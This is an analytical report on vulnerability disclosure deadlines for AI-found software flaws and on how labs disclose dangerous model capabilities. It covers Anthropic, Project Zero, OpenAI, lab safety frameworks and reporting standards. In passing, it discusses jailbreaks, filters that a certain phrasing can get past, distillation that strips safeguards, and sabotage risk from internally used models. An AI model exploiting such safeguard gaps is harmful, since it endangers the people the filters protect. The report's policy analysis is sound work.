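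Project Zero ignores the state of the fix mainly because of volume. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it used to exchange several messages with a vendor just to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. A deadline that depends only on the day of the report needs no negotiation, and software can enforce it. Silvanovich defends ignoring severity by arguing that it affects how much harm a flaw could do but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is true, but a vendor with fifty reports and time to fix ten still has to choose among them, and potential harm is an obvious basis for choosing.

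Anthropic sets deadlines by severity and generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw "medium" rather than "high" gains 15 days. The lower rating may often be honest, but Anthropic would have trouble telling when it wasn't.

The two organisations also disagree about what to do after a patch. Anthropic still thinks users benefit from a delay before it publishes full details, though it has cut the delay from 45 days to 30. Silvanovich's argument implies that the delay protects users very little, since an attacker with a good model can get the details from the patch. The delay might still stop attackers who lack the skill or the model to do this. Neither announcement includes evidence on how many such attackers remain.

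Project Zero chose to shorten its window gradually after asking the vendors it reports to most often. The vendors worried that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws, that vendors would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others, and that some vendors would decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. By Arora and colleagues' reasoning, a deadline backfires in that last case. Anthropic is moving to 30 days in one step and relying on extensions for difficult cases. It will negotiate separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard.

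In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. It expected models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, and argued that these might take longer to fix properly. It therefore left its disclosure timelines open, an approach it called "developer-friendly". OpenAI can still publish without the vendor's permission, for example if the vendor isn't acting diligently. But the vendor doesn't know when that might happen, so it has less reason to hurry than it would with a fixed deadline.

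### Did Anthropic copy Project Zero?

The November announcements came three days apart and gave similar reasons, but neither mentions the other. Three days is very little time to write a new policy, so Anthropic probably didn't start from Project Zero's published text. The differences over severity, extensions and patches also make simple copying unlikely. The two teams may have talked beforehand, or Anthropic may have brought forward a change it had already planned.

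Anthropic's previous policy looks more like imitation. Its 90-day window, possible 14-day extension and seven-day limit for flaws under attack all appear in the old version of Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Anthropic also says it aims to follow industry norms on disclosure. It seems to have adopted the existing norm, and both organisations then moved away from it because they faced the same problem.

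If so, the two new policies are weak evidence that one organisation leads and others follow. The shared problem also did not require a particular solution, as OpenAI's open-ended timeline shows. Better evidence of influence would be a developer adopting Anthropic's 30 and 45 days, or Project Zero's timetable, without an obvious reason of its own to choose those numbers.

### Has Anthropic kept to its own deadline?

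Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, including flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind its Project Glasswing security programme. On 2 November 2026, the dashboard listed 37,966 candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected flaw, checked or not (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%.

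"Disclosed" here means reported privately to the software's maintainers, as Openwall (2026) noted in May. By then Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, about 6%. The proportion has since doubled but remains low, partly because so many of the reports are recent. In early September, Garrity counted only about 2,300 flaws reported by Anthropic, so most of the maintainers' 90-day windows were probably still open in November.

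In its November announcement, however, Anthropic admitted that it still hadn't published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It didn't say how many. Garrity had already counted ten overdue findings in June and expected 168 more to reach the deadline within 30 days. Anthropic has now given the maintainers another 30 days, until about mid-December, and has promised to publish the reports after that.

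Project Zero's deadline worked largely because the team published flaws that weren't fixed in time. Anthropic is cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 without having consistently enforced the longer one, though waiting may have been kinder to users of the affected software. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the overdue flaws have already gone unfixed for more than 90 days. Maintainers will have more reason to take the 30-day deadline seriously if Anthropic publishes the overdue reports as promised.

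A shorter window also doesn't reduce delays before a report, because the window opens only when Anthropic contacts the maintainer. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 will be duplicates or bugs already reported by somebody else, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic believes, a flaw that waits two months in this queue is as exposed as one that waits two months for a patch, and the maintainer can't start fixing it. The queue is also a target for attackers. Sistany argues that a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is worth more to them than the source code, because somebody has already done the searching.

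### Why VulnCheck's numbers look so much worse

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, makes Anthropic's record sound dismal. Most prominently, it compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes. It also reports that between early September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

VulnCheck took its count of fixes from Anthropic's ledger, which accompanies the dashboard. Each entry in the ledger starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to check that they match what Anthropic recorded. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the entries.

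| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, which nearly matches the dashboard's count of 5,087 flaws reported by Anthropic. For most of the 7,349 entries that VulnCheck describes as "made public", the public can see little more than a hash, a status and perhaps a severity rating.

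The counts of fixes seem to differ because of how the ledger uses the label "fixed". The dashboard counts 629 reported flaws for which the maintainer has since released a patch. Only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*. In September, the entries marked "fixed" covered 113 named projects, and Anthropic names a project only once the disclosure window has closed, so the label probably applies only to flaws whose details Anthropic has revealed. The other 412 patched flaws would then be among the 4,866 marked as reported. The dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 between Garrity's September and November reviews, an increase of 208 rather than 15.

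Comparing the 629 patches with all 37,966 candidates, as VulnCheck does, also exaggerates the failure. Many of the candidates may not be flaws at all, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The 5,087 reports are a better denominator.

VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's *own* findings. A bug that an outsider had already reported would normally be listed as "withdrawn". The duplicates show that Anthropic's models reported the same bugs more than once and that its early records were untidy.

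VulnCheck has a stronger case against Anthropic's 94.2% "true positive rate". This is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real, including known bugs and bugs the maintainer won't fix. Anthropic discloses this, but the figure still makes the reports sound more useful than they are. It also excludes 3,225 reports, well over half of the total, that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the outside firms' review.

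Claude's severity ratings are another weak point. In September, Garrity found that among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude had called 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers had called 51.3% critical or high. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see. That may explain the gap, but the maintainer still has to spend time correcting the rating.

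VulnCheck also argues that Anthropic overstated the danger, since attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to the company. Perhaps Anthropic did, but defenders look for flaws so that they can fix them before anyone uses them, and the low number of attacks could also mean that they succeeded.

### The load on maintainers

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and somebody has to read every report. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. In May, by Cornelißen's account, Stenberg's team spent hours checking five findings that Mythos had listed as confirmed and were left with one low-severity flaw. By November curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that Stenberg discussed publicly, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still needed assessment. We can't judge the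 general accuracy of Anthropic's reports from one project, especially one whose code people have searched unusually thoroughly. Even so, a maintainer who has received reports like these has good reason to doubt that the next one deserves an urgent response.

Anthropic's shortage of reviewers has added to the problem. By October it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and sends the findings straight to maintainers who sign up. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Some of them may prefer an unchecked list now to a checked one next year, but this moves the checking from a well-funded company to maintainers, who have the least time for it.

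The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, so maintainers don't face a 30-day limit on what may be a false alarm. But as Zorz observes, Anthropic hasn't said what deadline applies instead. Unreviewed reports could make up a large part of what it sends.

For reviewed flaws, Anthropic promises to include a suggested patch where possible and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It also offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to its models. The agreement on pace is probably the most useful, because a project can ask for fewer reports at a time. But it doesn't bind other finders. From January 2027, a maintainer could have 30 days for a serious flaw reported by Anthropic, 90 days (later 60) for one from Project Zero, and no deadline for one from OpenAI. The maintainer may well deal with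 them in that order, even if the flaw from OpenAI is the most dangerous.

Some maintainers have started to set their own disclosure terms. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. The disclosure window for those flaws is now zero. That is tolerable if the flaws are minor and the burden of handling them privately outweighs the benefit, but it relies on the finder to judge severity correctly before anyone else has looked.

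### China's reporting rule

In China, the state learns of many flaws before there is a patch. Rules in force since September 2021 require companies that supply software and network products there to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. The rules also restrict publication before a fix is available, and forbid passing unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. This ban could prevent someone in China who finds a flaw from asking a foreign coordinator for help when the supplier doesn't reply.

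The rule weakens the promise of private disclosure, because a vendor it covers may have to share a finder's report with the ministry almost immediately. The government could use the report to warn Chinese companies, but it could also pass it to its own hackers. Officials could know about an unpatched flaw for up to 88 days before the public did under a 90-day window, compared with up to 28 days under a 30-day window. This is another argument for shorter deadlines, though neither Project Zero nor Anthropic mentions it, and it would hold even if AI had not made rediscovery more common.

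## How far do the rules for software flaws carry over to dangerous capabilities?

Disclosure deadlines work for software largely because they pressure the one company that can repair the flaw. If a lab discovers that its model can break into power stations or help design a pathogen, nobody can issue a patch that protects everyone. The lab also owns the model it tested, so usually no outsider can set a deadline.

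| | Software flaw | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the problem | Often an outsider, such as another company's researchers | Usually the developer, or testers it has let in |
| Who can fix it | The software's maker | The developer can restrict its own model, but others must protect whatever the model could attack |
| What counts as a fix | A patch that users have installed | No single event, since defences improve gradually |
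| Who sets the clock | The finder or a coordinator | Nobody formally; in practice, whoever next builds or steals a model with the same ability |
| Whether an outsider can verify the claim | Yes, with a copy of the software | Only with access to the model, often with its safeguards removed |
| What publication gives an attacker | A target, until users install the patch | Encouragement and perhaps a method, of limited use without a capable model |

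### Nobody outside the lab can start the clock

Project Zero could impose a deadline on Microsoft because Project Zero already knew about the flaw. When a lab tests an unreleased model, most of the people who know the result work for the lab, which could lose from the result becoming public. Hired testers may also know the result, but a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from revealing it.

After release, an independent researcher might find an ability that the lab missed or kept quiet about, and threaten to publish it in 90 days. The lab could add filters or withdraw the model, but it couldn't make hospital networks safer. If it did nothing, publication would mainly hurt the hospitals. Publishing a software flaw before it is patched also puts users at risk, but a patch usually follows soon afterwards and ends most of the danger.

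### Why fixing one model isn't enough

Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the same ability from a rival's model. Rivals can also copy abilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum told a US House subcommittee that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If someone then releases the student openly, attackers can use it without facing filters. The risk is real, though the Forum's members also have a commercial interest in stopping others from copying their models.

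Much of the repair work therefore falls to organisations that played no part in building the model. Hospitals have to secure old computer systems. Firms that make DNA to order have to improve their screening, because a check that only compares orders with known pathogens could miss a new one. Meserole is particularly worried about small operators in water, energy, health care and local government, which skilled attackers may once have thought weren't worth attacking.

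A lab can't brief thousands of such organisations and expect the news to stay private. News of Meltdown got out early even though far fewer organisations needed to know.

A simple calculation shows what this does to the idea of a deadline. Suppose that a lab warns defenders on day *t*, that they need *D* days to prepare, and that an attacker gets a model with the same ability on day *R*. The defenders are then exposed for:

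*t* + *D* − *R* days, or not at all if the result is negative.

Suppose defenders need 240 days after a warning to prepare, and an attacker gets the AI model on day 180. A warning on day 0 leaves them exposed for 60 days, and a warning on day 90 leaves them exposed for 150. In the analysis by Arora and colleagues, a deadline helps because it leads the vendor to release its patch sooner. Here, the defenders can work faster, but a deadline won't delay the attacker's access to the AI model.

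A public announcement could change both *D* and *R*. If it encouraged a rival and brought the attacker's date forward to day 120, the exposure after a day-0 warning would double to 120 days. But if the publicity also persuaded defenders to finish in 160 days rather than 240, the exposure would fall to 40 days. An announcement therefore reduces exposure only if it saves the defenders more days than it saves the attackers. Defenders who would be slow with or without an announcement, such as hospitals with fixed budgets, would gain least.

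### How much does the bare news give away?

There is little evidence on how much rivals learn from hearing only that something is possible. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, cite GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model whose release probably sped up the development of similar ones. They attribute the speedup partly to publicity and partly to technical insights OpenAI revealed and the growth of open-source tools. We can't tell from this case how much publicity alone would have done.

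Wasil and colleagues also argue that a lab has reason to wait when it is unsure, because disclosure can't be undone. This argument only partly holds for dangerous capabilities, because defenders can't recover the time they lose while the lab waits. In the example above, each day of delay leaves them exposed for another day.

News of a dangerous capability should matter less if rivals already expected it. Meserole argues that the hacking abilities of 2026 models were on trend. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. By then the leading models scored around 80%, and Claude Mythos Preview later reached 93%. A rival who followed these scores would not have been very surprised to hear that a model had become good at finding flaws. But the test measures software engineering rather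 than hacking. A smooth trend in scores also doesn't show which attack will become possible next, so an announcement that names the attack could still save a rival some searching.

### What an outsider can check

Software flaws are easier to verify because outsiders can run the software themselves. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, propose that independent organisations repeat the attack under three conditions:

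*D* = *V* ∧ ¬*N* ∧ ¬*F*

Here *D* means that the tester has confirmed the flaw. The attack must work on the vulnerable version (*V*) and fail on both a harmless control (*N*) and the repaired version (*F*). Testers still need to be careful. For example, with the flaws in the programming language PHP that its maintainers fixed in October 2026, a result from one server set-up might not hold for another, and installing the patch doesn't prove that the old, vulnerable process has stopped running.

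A tester could adapt part of this to a capability by using an older model as the control, but there is no repaired version to test. Running the same model with its safeguards on shows whether the safeguards work, not whether the model has lost the ability. A failed attempt to reproduce the finding also proves little, as with any low test score. Most outsiders can't even try while the model is unreleased, so they rely on the lab's own account or on a tester the lab has given access.

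### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The most detailed attempt to adapt the software rules is the 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, the US early-warning system described earlier. It keeps the roles of finder and coordinator but replaces the vendor with a much wider group of defenders.

Finders include the labs, the testers they hire, independent researchers and government evaluators. They would report evidence of a capability on a standard form to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would collect only the information it needed to judge the report's importance and decide who should receive it. It would then alert a working group for the relevant risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The defenders in each group would come from government agencies, AI companies and outside organisations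 such as DNA synthesis firms. The public would be told later, to give the defenders as much time as possible.

The proposal includes a hypothetical cyber case:

1. An AI company tests a model partway through training and finds a leap in its ability to discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure unaided.
2. The company reports this directly to the government coordinator.
3. The coordinator informs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the working group on cyber threats.
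4. CISA verifies the test result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and restricts its use.
5. Federal agencies responsible for different sectors work with the company, using the model to find flaws so that operators can patch them. Policymakers also require AI developers to guard against theft.
6. Over the next year, attacks on infrastructure succeed much less often. An adversary then develops a similar model and tries to use it, with minimal effect.

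The good outcome depends on a long head start and fast repairs, and neither looks safe to assume. Meserole cites strong hacking results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the UK AI Security Institute published on 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic published its system card for Mythos. The tests were different, and OpenAI is not a hostile state, but a year's lead is not guaranteed. Repairs have also been slow, as the backlog of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects shows.

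The scenario also begins with a company that volunteers bad news before it has finished training the model. Because companies might not do this, the proposal calls for Congress to make reporting mandatory, with protection for trade secrets and whistleblowers. A mandate would help, but officials would still struggle to spot a company that hadn't tested thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

#### Which parts exist in 2026

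The closest thing to the proposed coordinator is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Part of the proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finders | Labs, hired testers and government evaluators all do this work |
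| Federal duty to report capabilities | President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required some reports; the testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is voluntary |
| Government coordinator | CAISSI is the companies' main contact for testing, but has no announced duty to warn defenders |
| Working groups | A group of experts from several agencies, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives feedback on tests |
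| Standard form for capabilities | None of the 12 AI reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed has a separate category for them |
| Route to defenders outside government | Labs choose partners for their own programmes, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |

Funding is another gap. By the proposal's estimate, the coordinator would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. CAISSI receives $10 million a year for all its work, including testing models.

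### The nearest existing coordinators

#### The Frontier Model Forum

Under the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement, its six members can tell one another about capabilities of concern as well as flaws and threats. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* also describes early briefings on members' publications. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms. This is close to ordinary software practice, since each firm could check its own models for the same weaknesses.

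The Frontier Model Forum lists safety testing among the permitted uses of shared information. So if one member reported that its model could plan an attack on a water system, another could test its own model for that ability and improve its filters. The terms wouldn't allow the second firm to use the report to make its model better at such attacks, but its researchers would still know what they had read. The full agreement isn't public, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, and outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

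Outsiders can see the categories and a few general examples of what members have shared, but not how often members share or whether any firm has ever reported a new capability to the others before announcing it. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced plans for a trial with other frontier AI companies. In May, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. At that point, xAI and the leading Chinese labs were outside the arrangement, and so were the hospitals and utilities that would have to prepare.

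#### The US and UK government testers

CAISI receives the model itself, which is more useful than a description. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by the center's parent institute, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and testers from other agencies can take part, in classified facilities if necessary. These arrangements solve much of the verification problem, at least for officials.

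The public sees much less. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others hope that the connection will bring it influence and money. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House hadn't released the testing framework it had finalised in August.

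A coordinator that tells the public nothing could still be warning the right people, but outsiders can't check whether it is. Software coordinators such as CERT/CC eventually publish advisories, which let others see what they did with a report.

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models that developers share with it, and has about eight times CAISI's budget. It publishes some of its results, including the April evaluation of GPT-5.5, so outsiders can compare a developer's claims with an independent measurement. The published reports don't show what the institute has found and kept private, or which companies and agencies it has warned.

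### Reports from outside researchers

The rules for software flaws carry over best to flaws in the models themselves, such as jailbreaks. An outsider can find a jailbreak by using the public product, the developer can reproduce it, and a change to the filters may fix it. Reporting a jailbreak privately before publishing it makes sense for the same reasons as in software.

The main obstacle to carrying over the rules for software flaws is practical. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know where to report flaws, even to OpenAI or Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems they surveyed accepted anonymous reports, and eight passed information to other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Someone who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models often had to report it to each company separately.

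FLARE-AI is an open-source system that turns one submission into a standard report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It accepts hazards that haven't yet caused harm, so a researcher could probably use it to report a dangerous capability too. But sending such a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely. Changing a filter also won't help if an open-weight model has the same capability.

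### Why keep the comparison?

In hacking, much of the danger from a capability comes through ordinary software flaws. A model that can break into a water utility does so by exploiting weaknesses in particular products, many of which have a vendor who can fix them. The lab can report those weaknesses under the usual rules while it decides what to say about the model. The comparison with software flaws is much weaker in biology, where there may be no equivalent of a vendor to notify and a new vaccine or screening method could take years.

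Patches have also never been the only protection against software flaws, because the vendor or whoever found the flaw can often suggest a workaround until a patch is ready. Telling a utility to disconnect its pumps from the office network is the same kind of advice, and the utility can follow it without having the attack code or knowing the name of the model.

Labs could also borrow some of the record-keeping. Wasil and colleagues recommend storing sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A lab could also publish a hash of each test report, as Anthropic does for software flaws, to prove later when it had the result. The hash would make it harder for the lab to claim ignorance afterwards, but it wouldn't show that the result was correct or that the lab had recorded every finding.

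Deadlines may still be useful if they govern when labs tell officials rather than when they publish. A 2022 US law provides for critical-infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, and the 2024 proposal suggests a time limit for labs to report capabilities too. A lab can meet such a deadline without waiting for anyone to write a patch. It is hard to decide when the time limit should start, though, because a capability may emerge over weeks of testing and a lab that wanted more time could keep calling its results preliminary.

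## How do labs decide what to publish about a model's dangerous capabilities?

A lab's own rules and the executives who apply them largely determine what the public learns about a dangerous capability, because outsiders can't set a deadline for disclosure. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares it with one other officer. Google doesn't name the person or committee responsible. All three companies have promised to disclose something, but mostly about models they release, so a lab can often stay quiet about a dangerous model it uses only in-house.

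### From a test result to a release decision

A lab can take weeks to confirm a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the unreleased model, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). It paused work and slowed Astra down. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

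Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts by running automated tests on the model. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score that suggests the model may have become dangerous. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group considers the scores and the quality of the tests, then decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. If it isn't sure, it can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory trial or red-teaming by experts.

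If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how someone could cause harm with it, which safeguards would prevent that and how much risk would remain. The group, whose members the leadership appoints, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt its development until it has specified the safeguards that this level requires.

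Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an earlier warning, an "alert threshold" slightly below each Critical Capability Level, in case a model becomes dangerous before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. Before the general release of a model that reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" judges the argument, but the framework doesn't identify its members.

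Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed scores, because the company doesn't think it can specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) had reported that ruling out that a model had crossed one threshold, for automating AI research, was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it wanted. Specialists at the company now draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, usually receive the report after that decision.

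These arrangements let people with an interest in releasing the model judge how dangerous it is. They may well judge honestly, but when the evidence is ambiguous, a lab can put off some of its obligations by concluding that the model falls just short of the threshold.

### What the labs have promised to disclose

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
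| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse it | An unnamed "governance function" |
| To the public | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some much more capable models | Test results and the reasons for release, for "major deployments"; also safeguards if the model is above the High threshold | No public report promised in the section on disclosures |
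| To governments | The most worrying routes to new chemical or biological weapons, with policy recommendations | No general duty to notify | An "aim" to share information about unmitigated, material risks to public safety |
| Grounds for holding back | Law, intellectual property, public safety, privacy and possibly others | Intellectual property and safety, as examples | Confidentiality, security and proprietary information |

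OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Google's promise to governments depends on how much risk remains after safeguards. If a model could break into power stations but Google judged its filters adequate, the promise wouldn't apply. Officials might then learn nothing about the ability, even though another company could soon build a similar model with worse filters.

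As of December 2025, Anthropic's policy committed the company to notifying a government authority if a model needed protections above its second safety level, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The July 2026 version doesn't list this among its governance commitments. Anthropic now covers legal requirements in separate documents, so it may still notify officials where the law requires it.

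Labs' promises are weakest for models they keep internal. For example, a lab might discover that an unreleased model can help amateurs make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's publication clause covers only major deployments. Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, but this clause doesn't cover biological weapons. Google's commitment applies only if it considers the risk both material and unmitigated, which is unlikely if only its own staff can use the model. All three could stay silent without breaking their published commitments, even though someone might steal the model or an employee might misuse it.

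Anthropic's current policy also has no separate threshold for hacking, the ability that led it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic could still report such an ability voluntarily, but the policy doesn't specifically require it to.

#### Who checks the redactions

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for cutting material from a report. It must acknowledge every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each. At least 200 employees see the full version of a Risk Report and could object if the public version were misleading.

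The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that Anthropic believes can automate AI research and the redactions prevent a reader from judging the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and they assess whether the redactions were reasonable and whether the argument is sound. For the many reports that don't meet the conditions, readers have to trust Anthropic's choice of what to remove.

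GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its researchers hoped that other companies would adopt the reports, but worried that some would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### One biology result at three levels of detail

The labs' frameworks give only general reasons for holding information back, but the Frontier Model Forum's biology tiers sort 18 kinds of information into three groups: public, shared among trusted experts, and private. The trusted experts include government agencies, other AI developers and selected researchers. Private information goes only to people who need it to reduce the risk.

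The table shows how a lab might report one invented result at each tier. In this example, the lab has tested its model on written questions about fixing failed virology experiments.

| Tier | What the lab might write |
|---|---|
| Public | "With biological filters off, the model scored 62% on our private test. Virologists averaged 41%. We include one question with the virus's name removed. The test does not measure practical laboratory skill. We rate the risk before safeguards as High." |
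| Trusted experts | "Most of the advantage came at two stages of the work, named below, which matter to the attack scenario in the appendix. We also describe the tools and extra training that produced the 62%." |
| Private | "The version we plan to release still answers some of these questions when a user phrases them in a certain way. The wording is attached for the team repairing the filter." |

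One example of the public tier comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. It tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter off. The model scored higher than all the human experts on written tests of biological knowledge. It also did well on tasks that required it to act on its own, though those results were less conclusive. Readers learn which model SecureBio tested, under what conditions and how it compared with people, but nothing that would help them make anything dangerous.

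The tier may change with the result for eight of the 18 kinds of information, including the model's name, sample tasks and the main findings. A lab that found something alarming could therefore cut the public statement in the table to its last sentence and still follow the guidance. That may sometimes be right, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether the lab had a good reason or was withholding the rest for its own convenience.

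The Forum suggests that labs could share details of a specific vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This resembles a software disclosure window, except that the lab sets its own deadline.

Experts also disagreed about whether labs should publish their elicitation methods. Many wanted them to, but others worried that attackers would learn how to get more out of a model. The Forum therefore put the details in the middle tier, though it thought labs might safely publish the number of hours spent on elicitation.

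### What a reader needs to judge a result

The public statement in the table is fairly open by current standards, but it leaves out how many questions the test had, which would help readers a lot without helping poisoners. If there were 20, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way, so the model's true score could be as low as the virologists' 41%. With 500 questions, the margin would be about four points, and the model's lead would be much more convincing.

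McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting such details, which they developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability and has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, in six groups.

- **Threat:** which danger the test is relevant to, and what score would show that the model has or lacks the ability.
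- **Test:** how many questions it has, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the lab tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers drew out its abilities.
- **Performance:** average or best scores, how many times the lab ran the test, and the margin of error.
- **Comparison:** how well people did, who they were and how the lab recruited them, or another comparison if a human one isn't feasible.
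- **Interpretation:** what the lab concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone significantly disagreed.

The question about which score would count as dangerous is especially useful if the lab answers it before testing. Otherwise the lab can see a score of 62%, set the danger threshold at 70%, and report that the model is below it. The question about time matters because labs often write these reports on a commercial schedule, with several teams under pressure.

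Some STREAM criteria conflict with the Forum's tiers. McCaslin and colleagues want adequate detail about elicitation in the public report, whereas the Forum would send much of it only to trusted experts. McCaslin and colleagues would let a lab leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. Readers wouldn't see those details, but they would know that a body with no stake in the release had seen them. This seems a sensible compromise if the body has the staff to check the details and the freedom to criticise them.

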